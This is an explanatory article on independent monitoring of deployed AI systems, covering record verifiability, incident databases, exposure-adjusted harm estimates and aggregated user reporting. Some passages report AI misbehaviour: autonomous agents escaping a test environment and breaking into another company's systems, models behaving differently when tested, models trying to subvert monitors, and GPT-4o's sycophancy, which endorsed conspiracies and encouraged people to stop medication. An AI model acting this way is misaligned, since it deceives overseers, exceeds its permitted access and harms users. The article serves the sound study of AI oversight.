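# Independent Third-Party Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems

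## What independent monitoring is and what makes a record verifiable

Independent third-party monitoring of AI is the repeated measurement of a deployed AI system by people who neither build nor operate it. A deployed system includes the model, the operator's instructions to it, the tools it can call, the filters around it and the interface through which people use it. Monitors try to find out how the whole system behaves in ordinary use and what harm it does. Many of them are academics, journalists or advocacy groups, and they produce records such as lists of incidents, sets of test answers and files of conversations that users have handed over. A record is verifiable if someone other than its maker can check where it came from, when it was made and whether anyone has altered it since.

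Monitoring overlaps with auditing. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (2026), a paper on checking AI systems against formal rules, separates the two by timing, with monitors observing a system continuously while it runs and auditors mostly examining its past behaviour.

### Why tests before release fall short

Companies and government institutes test AI systems before release, and these tests catch faults that developers then fix. But they are a poor guide to how a system behaves in use, partly because a test set includes only the questions its designers thought of. Teachers and programmers ask the same model for very different things, and new uses appear after launch, as Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) point out in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*. Most AI systems can also give different answers to the same input, so a system may pass a test by luck. If a chatbot gives a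 dangerous answer once in 100,000 conversations, a test of 1,000 conversations has about a 1% chance of catching it, but a product with a million conversations a day will give that answer about ten times a day.

Developers also adjust the model and the software around it, and users change their habits. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that an accurate audit finding can become misleading "within days or weeks". Some models can detect when someone is testing them, so they may behave differently the rest of the time.

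Some effects of AI systems on people build up slowly. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026), a proposal for evaluating AI over its whole life, lists dependency, the replacement of human company and the loss of skills among the harms that only continuous monitoring can detect. Averages may hide these harms. For example, longer sessions can indicate healthy interest in adults but unhealthy attachment in teenagers, so a monitor who combines the two groups could miss the problem.

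### Who monitors, and how much they can see

In a first-party assessment, a company examines its own product. In a second-party assessment, the reviewers have a contract with the company, and in a third-party assessment, the reviewers are more independent of the company. *Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025), a survey for the US nonprofit Center for Democracy & Technology, treats these labels as rough points on a spectrum. In Bogen's view, independence depends on who picks the systems and the questions, who decides what to publish, and whether the reviewer hopes for more work from the same client.

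Two audits of hiring software were carried out on different terms. HireVue retained an auditing firm and then put the report behind a legal agreement. Pymetrics worked with academics who published their contract, protocol and budget. It paid their university before they delivered results and could edit the findings only to protect proprietary information. Other scholars still criticised the pymetrics audit for apparent conflicts of interest. Bogen rates both audits as only moderately independent. Brundage and colleagues use "third-party" more loosely, applying it also to auditors who see a company's confidential material under a nondisclosure agreement.

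Access is separate from independence. With black-box access, an investigator can only send inputs and read outputs. Full or "white-box" access covers the model's trained parameters, its training data and the process that produced it. Partial or "grey-box" access has two meanings in the literature. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) uses it to mean access to the logs, instructions and stored documents of a running system, which is what a firm holds when it deploys someone else's model. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) uses it to mean a limited view into the model, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible words. Logs, unlike word probabilities, can show what a system told a particular person on a given day.

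Outside researchers and ordinary users usually have only black-box access to a model. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports experiments in which how much this limits an audit depended on the question. The researchers trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied their level of access to the audited model, the number of queries and the size of the auditing network. More queries and a larger network helped more than deeper access in estimating how differently a model treats two groups of people, but deeper access was decisive in catching a developer passing off the answer to one input as the answer to another. The results suggest that outsiders with plenty of queries can measure average behaviour quite well but are badly placed to detect cheating. The audited models were small classifiers trained for the study, so the exact trade-offs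 may not carry over to a commercial chatbot.

Monitors who work inside a company can face limits on what they examine and publish. In 2026 autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers conducted the only external investigation, working for six days at OpenAI's offices. They had seven questions, agreed in advance, and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could redact anything non-public from their report.

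### What practitioners say is missing

An early map of the field came from Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*. They sorted what one might want to know after release into three classes:

- **Model integration and usage:** which products and industries use a model, and how much. The companies that host models usually hold this.
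- **Application usage:** what people do with a particular product. The product's developer holds it, and the host often processes it as well.
- **Impact and incidents:** the effects on people and society, which researchers have to piece together from incident reports, surveys and economic statistics.

The scheme was meant to link the three, so that a reported harm could be traced to a pattern of use and then remedied. Third parties could rarely do this because they relied mostly on public sources, and the paper called on governments to take the lead.

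It became one of the starting points for a larger US government review, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in March 2026 as report AI 800-4, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026). Staff at NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three online workshops in April and May 2025, one for federal staff, one for invited outside experts and a large one for NIST's AI Consortium. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* puts total attendance at over 250, although its figures for the three sessions add up to 216. The staff also reviewed 87 papers, starting from 23 and following citations. Two reviewers then sorted the participants' remarks into six categories of monitoring. The examples below adapt remarks from the workshops.

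| Category | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Detecting when a model has gone stale |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Timing a set task and logging downtime |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and is its output good? | Following how well people and an AI tool work together over time |
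| Security | Can the system withstand attack and misuse? | Checking whether a model tries to subvert its monitors |
| Compliance | Does the system follow laws and rules? | Comparing actual use with the developer's acceptable-use policy |
| Large-scale impacts | Does the system promote human flourishing? | Looking for side effects on people who never used it |

The participants complained that they had no standards to monitor against and often did not know what to measure. Each incident database applies its own criteria. One participant said that recording uncertainty was "underappreciated, in fact, ignored".

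The recurring complaint about visibility was that nobody sees the whole system. Developers, hosts and application providers each have part of the information, and employers may not know which AI tools their staff use on personal accounts.

Information sharing was no better. According to the literature, there is no central body to receive reports, and participants were unsure where to report a model's bad behaviour as opposed to an ordinary security flaw. Companies have little incentive to share, and some cannot lawfully do so because their logs contain personal data. Participants also noted that outside evaluations are "often one-off events", whereas monitoring is ongoing.

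This evidence concerns what practitioners find difficult and does not measure how deployed systems behave. The workshop quotations come from notes because nobody recorded the sessions. But the complaints have lasted, and NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a November bulletin about a later meeting with more than 400 participants, still lists evidence collection and the sharing of incident information as future work.

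### Four questions to ask of any record

In an invented case, a man who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, complains to a consumer group about a pharmacy chain's chatbot. He says the chatbot told him that ibuprofen was safe for his back pain, and that he took it for a week and then went to hospital with a bleeding ulcer. He attaches a screenshot. The pharmacy rents the underlying model from an AI company through an API, an interface that lets programs send requests to a model and receive answers.

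**Did this output occur?** The screenshot is weak evidence, since anyone can edit a web page's text before capturing it. A time-stamped copy on the pharmacy's server would be much better, and a digital signature added when the message was sent would be better still, because an outsider could check it. But the server copy may not exist. Dehghantanha and Homayoun note that the full text a model receives, including its instructions and any documents it looked up, usually disappears with the request unless someone has logged it. Asking the chatbot again would reveal little about what it said the first time. It might show that the system can produce such advice, but a good answer would not prove that it never did.

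**Did this system produce it?** Even if the pharmacy's log confirms the wording, it may still be unclear which version of the model wrote the answer, under which instructions, and whether an outdated leaflet in the pharmacy's document store caused the error. The AI company may have changed the model since. The consumer group would need a verifiable, time-stamped link between the answer and the exact model and configuration that produced it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call this model version attestation and count it among the field's missing tools. Without it, the group has to reconstruct the link from the pharmacy's configuration history and the AI company's records, neither of which it controls.

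Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe a similar hypothetical case, in which a financial firm's assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product. The model's provider has full access and traces the behaviour, with high confidence, to corrupted training examples. The firm reaches a medium-confidence finding from its logs. The regulator, who sees only outputs, can show that the assistant behaves harmfully but not why, and then learns that the model has changed.

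The evidence on whether the conversation caused harm lies mostly outside the AI system. Hospital notes would show the bleeding and its date, and a receipt might show that the user bought the ibuprofen after the conversation. Someone would also have to ask what he would have done without the chatbot, since he may have been taking ibuprofen for months, or have read the warning on the packet and ignored it. Ulcers also have other causes. A doctor could judge whether the story is plausible, but a single case will seldom prove that the conversation caused the harm.

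**How common is it?** One complaint says almost nothing about this, and neither does a bare count of incidents. The missing figure is exposure, in this case the number of conversations in which people on blood thinners ask about painkillers. If every report is true, then

$$R = E \times h \times p$$

where $R$ is the number of reports, $E$ is exposure, $h$ is the harm rate (harmful events divided by exposure) and $p$ is the reporting probability, the chance that a harmful event ends up in the record. Say the group has 12 complaints and the pharmacy discloses 40,000 relevant conversations. If everyone who came to harm complained, the harm rate is 0.03%. If only one in fifty did, there were 600 cases and the rate is 1.5%. The complaints fit both figures equally well, so the group needs an estimate of $p$ from somewhere else, such as a survey of patients.

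A record can be verifiable and still not support the claim that someone bases on it. Signatures and timestamps can help establish that the words in a transcript appeared and which system wrote them, but they don't establish how often this happens or whether the words hurt anyone. Transcripts may also be missing for some real injuries.

### Measurement networks and open auditing

The consumer group cannot read the pharmacy's logs, but it can recruit volunteers to form a measurement network, in which many separate observers collect data by a common method and pool the results. Each observer has a vantage point, meaning the place, account, language and device from which they reach the system. A company may serve different versions to different users, and a researcher with only one vantage point would see only one version.

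Suppose 400 volunteers each ask the chatbot about warfarin and ibuprofen, and every answer is correct. By a standard statistical rule, the true rate of bad answers is probably below about 0.75%. The pharmacy's 40,000 conversations could still include up to 300 bad answers, and even that estimate assumes that volunteers ask the way patients do. The test also doesn't measure how many patients are injured.

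Such a network can be openly audited only if it publishes its methods, releases its raw data where privacy allows, and gives others a way to contest the results.

A published method should include more than a list of questions. Bogen recommends that assessors disclose their assumptions and the version of the system they examined, and that they define an acceptable result before they run the test. The dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US courts have used to predict reoffending, shows why assessors should define that result in advance. The news organisation ProPublica found that the tool was more likely to raise false alarms about Black defendants. The developer replied that the tool was fair by another standard, under which a given score should mean the same risk in every group. Vadlamani and colleagues observe that analysts who have not agreed on the criterion can reach opposite conclusions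 from the same data.

Privacy limits what a network can release. Timestamps and details of activity can identify a person even when the file contains no name. The volunteers' scripted questions are easy to publish in full, but real patients' conversations usually are not, so outsiders may have to rely on summaries or supervised access.

Brundage and colleagues want companies to have a structured chance to correct factual errors in the results without influencing the conclusions. Some legal cases offer a formal way to contest results. When Meta settled a US government case over discriminatory housing advertisements, the agreement provided for an outside reviewer to verify the company's compliance and let disputes go to court. A volunteer network has no court to settle disputes, so its critics need enough published material to rerun the test or reanalyse the data themselves. However, a company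 that knows the exact questions can tune its product to pass them. A network can wait until a round of testing ends to publish its questions, but it then has to write new ones for the next round and show that they are equally hard.

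## Incident databases built from news reports

Most of the public record of harm from deployed AI systems comes from journalism. Three databases group news articles into incidents, events in which an AI system's use or failure caused harm. The Responsible AI Collaborative, a nonprofit, runs the AI Incident Database (AIID). The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM). The third database is AIAAIC, which stands for AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies. Their totals keep rising, but each total depends heavily on how people and software find and count events.

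### How the three databases work

AIID opened to the public in November 2020 and relies on people to send in articles. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) report in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that by spring 2026 the database had received 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors. Most contributors submit articles they happen to come across, though some set up keyword alerts or use translation tools to search in other languages. Human editors then decide whether the article describes "an alleged harm or near harm event" involving an AI system. An entry therefore doesn't establish that the system did what the article says. The editors group articles about the same event under one number, and occasionally give a cluster of related events a single number.

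The database held 1,460 incidents in spring 2026. By 21 September, its newest entry had the ID number 1697, so the database held at most 1,697 incidents.

AIM is almost entirely automatic. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the steps. A news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same occurrence into an event. AIM takes the events with AI-related tags, about 1,000 a day. A small language model removes those that look irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to harm) and unrelated news. The models also classify each article separately, and if most of an event's articles get a different label from the event, AIM changes the event's label to match.

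To merge duplicates, software finds the ten existing summaries that most resemble a new one, and a language model determines whether any describes the same event. Articles can be added to an entry for only four days, so a later article, for instance one published when a court case opens, will probably become a separate entry. The OECD does not check whether the articles are accurate.

The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* (AIM) listed about 18,489 entries on 20 October 2026, up from about 14,557 in late April. It was then growing by roughly 26 entries a day. The AI Incident Database (AIID) added just over sixty in June and July 2025 combined, according to its blog. But many AIM entries describe no harm. In spring 2026, Mengesha and colleagues found that 5,312 of 14,530 were hazards, meaning events that could lead to harm but had not yet done so. Recent hazards include a plan to build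 a data centre in Nova Scotia and a warning about superintelligence from Elon Musk and other AI leaders.

People also curate AIAAIC by hand, and it covers controversies as well as incidents. The best indication of its size comes from *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026), which merged all three databases in September 2026 and found 9,001 distinct incidents since 2016. Of these, 2,872 were in AIID or AIAAIC, and the other 6,129 were only in AIM. AIID had fewer than 1,700 entries, so AIAAIC must have contributed over 1,100 that AIID lacked.

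The merger also shows how misleading a raw AIM total can be. The monitor held about 17,991 entries by the start of October, but roughly two-thirds of them were gone after the researchers removed events without harm, merged duplicates and excluded incidents already in the other databases.

### Where incidents drop out

Mengesha and colleagues describe six stages that an incident must pass through to enter a database. AIID's entry 1695 is an incident that passed through all six. An Australian woman agreed to let an AI tool transcribe her first appointment with a urologist, and the tool reportedly added to her medical record a false claim that she used psychedelic mushrooms.

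Someone first had to notice the error, and many patients never read their notes. They then had to attribute it to the AI tool, when it could easily have looked like the doctor's own mistake or a mix-up between two patients. A record also had to survive, and little evidence remains if a clinic overwrites a faulty note and keeps no earlier version. Someone then had to disclose the error, but a clinic gains nothing from the publicity, and a patient may not want her name in an article about drugs.

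Australia's public broadcaster, the ABC, published the story in mid-August 2026, and AIID captured it about five weeks later. Capture can take far longer. Another September entry is based on an October 2022 television report about a Kansas police lieutenant who used a licence-plate reader system to track his estranged wife.

The last stage is checking whether the event is in scope. AIID accepts alleged harm to a person, so the false drug claim fits. The OECD's definition covers injury to health, violations of rights, disruption of critical infrastructure, and harm to property, communities or the environment. Distress over a false medical note fits this definition less clearly, so the same event could count in one database and not in the other.

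Because these losses multiply, only about 12% of incidents would reach the database if 70% survived each of the six stages. Real survival rates also differ greatly between kinds of harm. A shocking reply from an American chatbot that spreads on social media has a good chance of being included. Mengesha and colleagues contrast this with a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people from certain postcodes. No single applicant can see the pattern or afford to pursue it, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model. Allmendinger and colleagues also warn that the databases overrepresent large, English-speaking companies.

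Companies could fill some of these gaps but rarely do. AIID began tagging official responses to incidents, following a practice from cybersecurity, but *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) reports that the database has recorded very few.

### What a rising count can mean

The formula for the pharmacy complaints applies equally to a database, so the growth of a recorded count is the product of the growth in exposure, harm rate and reporting probability:

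$$\frac{R_2}{R_1} = \frac{E_2}{E_1} \times \frac{h_2}{h_1} \times \frac{p_2}{p_1}$$

Suppose a database records 100 incidents with a type of AI product in one year and 300 in the next. Over the same period, use of the product doubles, and the chance that a harmful event reaches the database rises by half, perhaps because newspapers have assigned more reporters to AI. Those two changes account for the entire threefold increase (2 × 1.5 = 3), so the rate of harm per use has not changed.

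| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure (uses) | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Harm rate | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Harmful events | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Reporting probability | 10% | 15% |
| Recorded count | 100 | 300 |

Twice as many people were harmed, which may well deserve a response, but the risk per use did not change. Someone looking only at the database would see just the bottom row. If the reporting probability had stayed at 10%, the same two counts would mean that the harm rate had risen by half, to 0.15%. If the probability had doubled to 20%, the rate would have fallen by a quarter.

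The probability that an incident is reported can change for reasons unrelated to AI systems. In November 2024 the OECD replaced AIM's older machine-learning classifier with language models and has been relabelling earlier entries to match. Duplicates have a similar effect, because an event that stays in the news for months can produce several entries.

The OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. Using a share corrects for the press's growing interest in AI, but the amount of AI news is a poor measure of how much AI is used. More articles about AI companies' stock prices, for example, would lower the share even if AI products were no safer.

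The mix of incidents is just as hard to interpret. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, which uses a language model to classify AIID entries, attributes around half of reported incidents to systems that generate images, voices or video. Deepfakes have probably become more common, but they are also easy to report on because there is a recognisable victim and a picture to print. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, an OECD paper, sorts AIM's reports into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of the coverage. A theme's share can fall even as the harm it covers grows, if another theme grows faster.

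### Monitoring one kind of harm at a time

Mengesha and colleagues try to estimate harm and exposure separately. An analyst begins with a monitoring question that specifies the subject at risk, the opportunity for harm, the risk event to count and the timeframe, in the form "Among [subject] that [opportunity], how many [risk event] per [timeframe]?" The analyst must therefore decide at the start whether the unit is people, conversations or something else.

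The analyst then estimates harm and exposure for two periods, using the best evidence available. Tier 1 is a direct measurement from an authoritative source. Tier 2 combines partial sources and stand-in measures. An incident database can supply a minimum here, since the true harm can hardly be smaller than the harm it records. At Tier 3, experts suggest a plausible range. If that range spans more than a factor of 100, or the experts cannot agree, the analyst moves to Tier 4 and abstains. In this method, abstention is a legitimate finding because it shows where data are missing. The weaker of the two estimates sets the confidence of the whole result.

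The trends in exposure and in the harm rate together place the question in one of four trajectories.

| Trajectory | Exposure | Harm rate | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalating | Rising or flat | Rising | Urgent attention |
| Mitigating | Rising | Falling or flat | Close monitoring |
| Concentrating | Falling | Rising or flat | Targeted protection |
| Receding | Falling or flat | Falling | Continue the current strategy |

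The authors could not classify AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms or deepfake scams, so they abstained. Attackers don't announce their attempts and failed attacks mostly go unreported, so nobody knows how many there are.

#### The self-harm case

Their main example compares the number of conversations in 2024 and 2025 in which a US user seeks support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and the chatbot encourages them or fails to discourage them.

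The researchers gave this question to a language model, which read the AIID entries, marked those that matched, and estimated how many harmful events each represented. It found 2 matching entries in 2024, both individual suicides, and counted them as 2 harmful events. For 2025, it found 12 matching entries and estimated that they represented between 10,014 and 110,025 harmful events.

Almost the entire total came from two of the 12 entries, and harm did not actually grow by a factor of thousands. Six entries were individual cases of suicide, self-harm or suicidal thinking, and three reported safety tests in which chatbots had given bad answers. The other three, including the two that produced most of the total, were composite stories about a wider pattern. One of those two drew on a statement by OpenAI about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking. The other drew on an assessment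 of chatbot personas, on several platforms, that seemed designed to promote harms including suicide. The language model turned both into numbers of harmful events and added them to the individual cases.

AIM has the same weakness. It returned 8 matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025, but one case from 2024 and three from 2025 remained after the researchers removed composite stories and duplicates.

The AIID increase also fails a rule in the paper's search procedure, which requires at least three full matches in each year to report a trend. There were two in 2024, but the paper still cites the increase as pointing in the same direction as its main estimate.

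Mengesha and colleagues based that estimate on user numbers, web traffic and OpenAI's own figures on how often users discuss suicide and how often its models respond badly. They estimated that there were about 4 million US conversations about suicide in 2024 and 12 million in 2025, and that about 2.4 million and 4 million of these, respectively, included a bad response. The number of conversations roughly tripled while the number with a bad response grew by a factor of about 1.7, so the share with a bad response fell from about 60% to 33%.

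The final classification is "mitigating", with medium confidence. The researchers tested it with a simulation that randomly varied each harm estimate by a factor of about two and each exposure estimate by a factor of about 1.5 over many draws. The result was mitigating in 58.6% of draws, unclassifiable in 31.6% and escalating in 9.8%.

Even that may be generous, because the simulation treats its basic assumptions as given. The estimate assumes that 60% of responses were bad until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% for the rest of the year. It applies these figures to every chatbot, including the companion apps popular with teenagers. The assumed improvement therefore depends entirely on one company's measurements of its own models.

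Annual totals also hide when changes happened. Based on the paper's inputs, US chatbot use in December 2025 was about seven times that of January 2024, yet the number of bad responses was slightly lower. The yearly figures show only that bad responses increased. The estimate also doesn't show how many people were harmed, since a bad response doesn't necessarily harm anyone.

The databases contributed very little to this verdict. The estimate for 2024 was 2.4 million, with a minimum of 2 taken from AIID. AIID's entries were more useful for showing what can go wrong. For example, some users had confided in a chatbot over thousands of messages before they died.

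### Are incidents falling relative to use?

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the insurance field, makes a broader attempt to correct for exposure, using a measure similar to road deaths per mile driven. It compares an index of incidents with an index of use, both set to 1 in 2023. By 2025 the incident index had reached 3.77 and the usage index 19.26, so incidents per unit of use had fallen to 19.6% of the 2023 level. The lead author's employer underwrites AI risk and has a commercial interest in showing that the risk is manageable, but the paper openly discusses the index's weaknesses.

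The incident index averages four series: AIID entries about generative or frontier AI, disclosures by OpenAI, disclosures by Anthropic, and lawsuits. The usage index combines user numbers for ChatGPT and Gemini, daily ChatGPT messages, the volume of text and other data that models process, and business spending on model access, which counts double.

Trout and colleagues tested the result by removing one series at a time. The ratio still fell sharply in every version, to between 11.2% and 30.9% for 2025. When they removed two series at a time, the ratio fell in 44 of 45 versions, and the exception was mainly due to missing data for 2023.

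This is a good check on whether any one source drives the result, but it cannot detect a bias that most of the sources share. Recorded incidents divided by use equals the harm rate times the probability that a harm is recorded. If a mishap in 2025 was one-fifth as likely to be recorded as one in 2023, the index would have fallen just as far even if safety had not improved.

Such a fall is quite possible, because journalists lose interest in familiar failures, and a database with 123 named contributors and human editors could hardly have processed nineteen times as many incidents two years later. Trout and colleagues suspect that growing underreporting heavily outweighs the effect of greater media attention. If they are right, their index overstates the improvement.

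Other parts of the index have the opposite effect. The company disclosures include banned accounts and reports of child abuse material, which rise when a company gets better at catching misuse. Some count harm that the company prevented. Trout and colleagues argue that this inflates the incident index, so the true decline is larger than it looks. But it is odd to divide a measure by use when better safety work can raise it, and they concede that the index has weak "construct validity", meaning that it may not measure what they want it to.

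Use is also hard to define. Business spending on model access grew 25-fold, but spending does not measure the number of opportunities for harm. The amount of text models process grows when they reason at greater length, even if people ask no more questions.

The paper's most closely matched comparison uses data from one company, OpenAI. Between 2024 and 2025, its moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold while ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold, so the ratio of actions and reports to messages fell by 12.5%, whereas the combined index fell by more than half per year on average. The ratio also reflects changes in detection as well as in safety.

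Recorded incidents have probably grown more slowly than use, but three annual data points can't support the stronger claim that AI has become five times safer per use. The self-harm case points in the same direction, though it is not really independent evidence because both calculations rely on OpenAI's figures.

### What researchers learn by coding the entries

Researchers learn more from the databases when they read and classify the entries. Allmendinger and colleagues used the merged set of 9,001 incidents to examine whether companies warn investors about the kinds of harm their AI systems later cause. Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important.

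The language model Claude Opus 5.5 coded each incident from its database record and the linked articles, and had to support every label with a quotation and an explanation. It assigned one of 24 risk types, identified who was harmed, and named the companies that had provided or deployed the system. On a sample of 100 incidents, its agreement with a human coder was 0.92 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The model also coded passages about AI in 18,229 filings from 328 companies. For 1,901 incidents, the researchers could compare a filing from before the incident with one from after it.

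In half of those cases (950), no filing named the relevant type of risk either before or afterward. In another 845, the company disclosed it both times. Filings covered the risk type for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation.

Two incidents from November 2024 involving Alphabet, Google's parent company, illustrate the split. The Gemini chatbot told a student to die, a type of risk Alphabet's filings already mentioned. Changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%, but no filing named a matching risk.

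Companies reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents, or 1.7%, in their filings, so news databases preserve many events that are missing from companies' disclosures to investors. The test was lenient, because a general warning about inaccurate output could count as disclosure of a specific failure. But a risk type missing from a filing does not show that the company broke the law, since an incident can be serious for its victims and trivial for investors. The sample also leaves out private companies such as OpenAI, which has more incidents in the merged set than any SEC-registered company except Alphabet.

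*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,331 incidents in which a child came to harm or faced a credible risk of it, with 1,143 from AIM, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from AIID. After a pilot round, two researchers coded each incident independently and settled their disagreements by discussion. They recorded the harm to the child, the wider harm to society and the one failure most directly involved.

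Before those discussions, agreement on a sample of 150 incidents was 0.73 for the type of harm and 0.67 for the type of failure, on a scale similar to kappa. By convention, scores in that range support only tentative conclusions, and Jiao and colleagues treat all their findings about failures as provisional.

They attributed 779 incidents (59%) to how people and institutions had deployed or governed a system, 297 to misuse, 196 to faults in the model's own behaviour, and 59 to failures in handling data. If this pattern holds, testing a model on its own would miss most of the ways these children were harmed.

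In one case, an AI weapons detector at a Baltimore-area high school mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed him. The detector's mistake was fairly ordinary, but the school's procedure had no step for a person to confirm the alarm before an armed response. A tester with access only to the detector could have measured its false alarms without discovering that problem.

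News databases are most useful for cases like this. One well-documented entry can prove that a kind of harm occurs and show the steps that led to it, and other schools can use it to check their own procedures without knowing how often detectors fail. Estimating how common such arrests are would require knowing how many schools use the detectors, how many alarms they raise, and how many false alarms the press never reports.

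The same gap affects any ranking of harms. Sexualised depiction was the most frequent specific harm to individual children, with 316 incidents, compared with 79 for addiction or compulsive use. Jiao and colleagues warn against concluding that sexualisation is the bigger problem. Fake nude images of a classmate can lead to a police investigation and a news story within days, whereas a child's gradual dependence on a chatbot may never involve an event that a journalist could report.

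## Reports from the people affected

Users often notice a fault in an AI system before any journalist does. On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Within days users were posting conversations in which it endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medication. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's instructions. It began restoring the previous version on Monday. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025), free users had the old version back on Tuesday and paying users were due to get it later that day.

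OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company's checks before release missed the fault. The new version did well in automated tests, and a small group of trial users liked it. No test measured sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the expense of honesty or their welfare. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. The update had also trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably made it more agreeable and so contributed to the fault that other user feedback exposed.

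Luck also helped the complaints succeed. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, suspect that likes and reposts on Twitter gave OpenAI a crude count of how many people had the same problem. Complaints about sycophancy suited Twitter because the fault affected almost everyone and made funny or alarming screenshots. At about the same time, Reddit users were describing people close to them who had developed spiritual delusions during long exchanges with ChatGPT. National magazines covered these cases, but OpenAI took no comparable action. This problem was also harder to fix, since some cases had begun before the April update and rolling it back could not have cured them. Complaints about a fault that affected only a small group, such as people on blood thinners, would have been even less likely to spread online.

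### From complaints to aggregated reports

Dai, Raji and their co-authors, Benjamin Recht and Irene Chen, propose a more deliberate system called aggregated individual reporting. It covers one evaluated system, such as the pharmacy chatbot. The people who may report are the affected population, which can include patients' relatives as well as users. The administrator, which runs the reporting, could be the company that makes the product, an organisation that uses it (such as a hospital), or an outside body.

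People report specific experiences, the administrator combines the reports over time to look for patterns, and certain patterns lead to action. A company can withdraw a faulty version, a hospital can change its rules for using a tool, and an outside body can publish its findings or go to court. The outside body is the least likely to hide a bad result, but it can't repair the product and usually sees only the reports.

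Many complaint systems handle individual complaints but don't act on patterns across them. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint to the bank concerned, and the bank must respond. Academics have found troubling patterns in these complaints, but Dai, Raji and colleagues know of no enforcement action or legislation that resulted from them. FairFare pooled pay records from rideshare drivers, who used the resulting averages to organise and to win legislation. Mozilla's RegretsReporter collected YouTube videos that people wished they had not seen, and found that the site's recommendations accounted for a disproportionate share of them, especially for people who did not speak English. YouTube responded publicly but never said whether it had changed anything.

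News databases don't fit this model because they collect unrelated events from every AI system, which can't show how one product behaves. Dai, Raji and colleagues know of no public reporting system for AI in mainstream use that meets their definition.

### Testing whether one group reports too often

Sometimes the pattern is that a product harms one group more than others, which no single victim can see. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, devised a test for this. It compares a group's share of the reports, $\mu_G$, with its share of the people who use the system, $\mu_G^0$. The administrator chooses a factor $\beta$ greater than 1 and tests two hypotheses:

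$$H_0: \mu_G < \beta\mu_G^0 \qquad\qquad H_1: \mu_G > \beta\mu_G^0$$

With $\beta = 1.5$, for example, the administrator tests for groups that file more than 1.5 times as many reports as expected for their size. The administrator can test many groups at once, including overlapping ones such as women, people over 75 and women over 75.

Reports arrive one by one, and the administrator wants to raise an alarm as soon as the evidence allows. Repeating an ordinary significance test after every report would give too many false alarms, because a chance run of reports would eventually push the result past the threshold. One version of the method avoids this by treating the test as a series of bets against the null hypothesis, $H_0$.

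Suppose people over 75 make up 10% of the pharmacy chatbot's users, and the administrator tests ten age groups with $\beta = 1.5$, so the threshold share for the over-75s is 15%. Their pot starts at 1. Each report from someone over 75 multiplies it by 1.85, and each report from anyone else multiplies it by 0.85. If exactly 15% of reports come from the over-75s, the average multiplier is 1 (0.15 × 1.85 + 0.85 × 0.85), so the pot does not grow on average, and its chance of ever reaching 100 is at most 1%. Across ten groups, the chance of any false alarm is at most 10%, however often the administrator checks.

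Now suppose that 30% of reports come from people over 75.

| Reports so far | From over-75s | Pot |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6 | 4 |
| 40 | 12 | 17 |
| 60 | 18 | 70 |
| 70 | 21 | 142 |

The alarm sounds between the 60th and 70th report. This example uses fixed multipliers, but the published method adjusts the size of the bet as reports come in.

#### What the alarm assumes about reporters

The alarm shows that older people are overrepresented among the reports. They may be harmed more often, or they may just complain more. The two explanations multiply:

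$$\frac{\mu_G}{\mu_G^0} = \frac{h_G}{h} \times \frac{\rho_G}{\rho}$$

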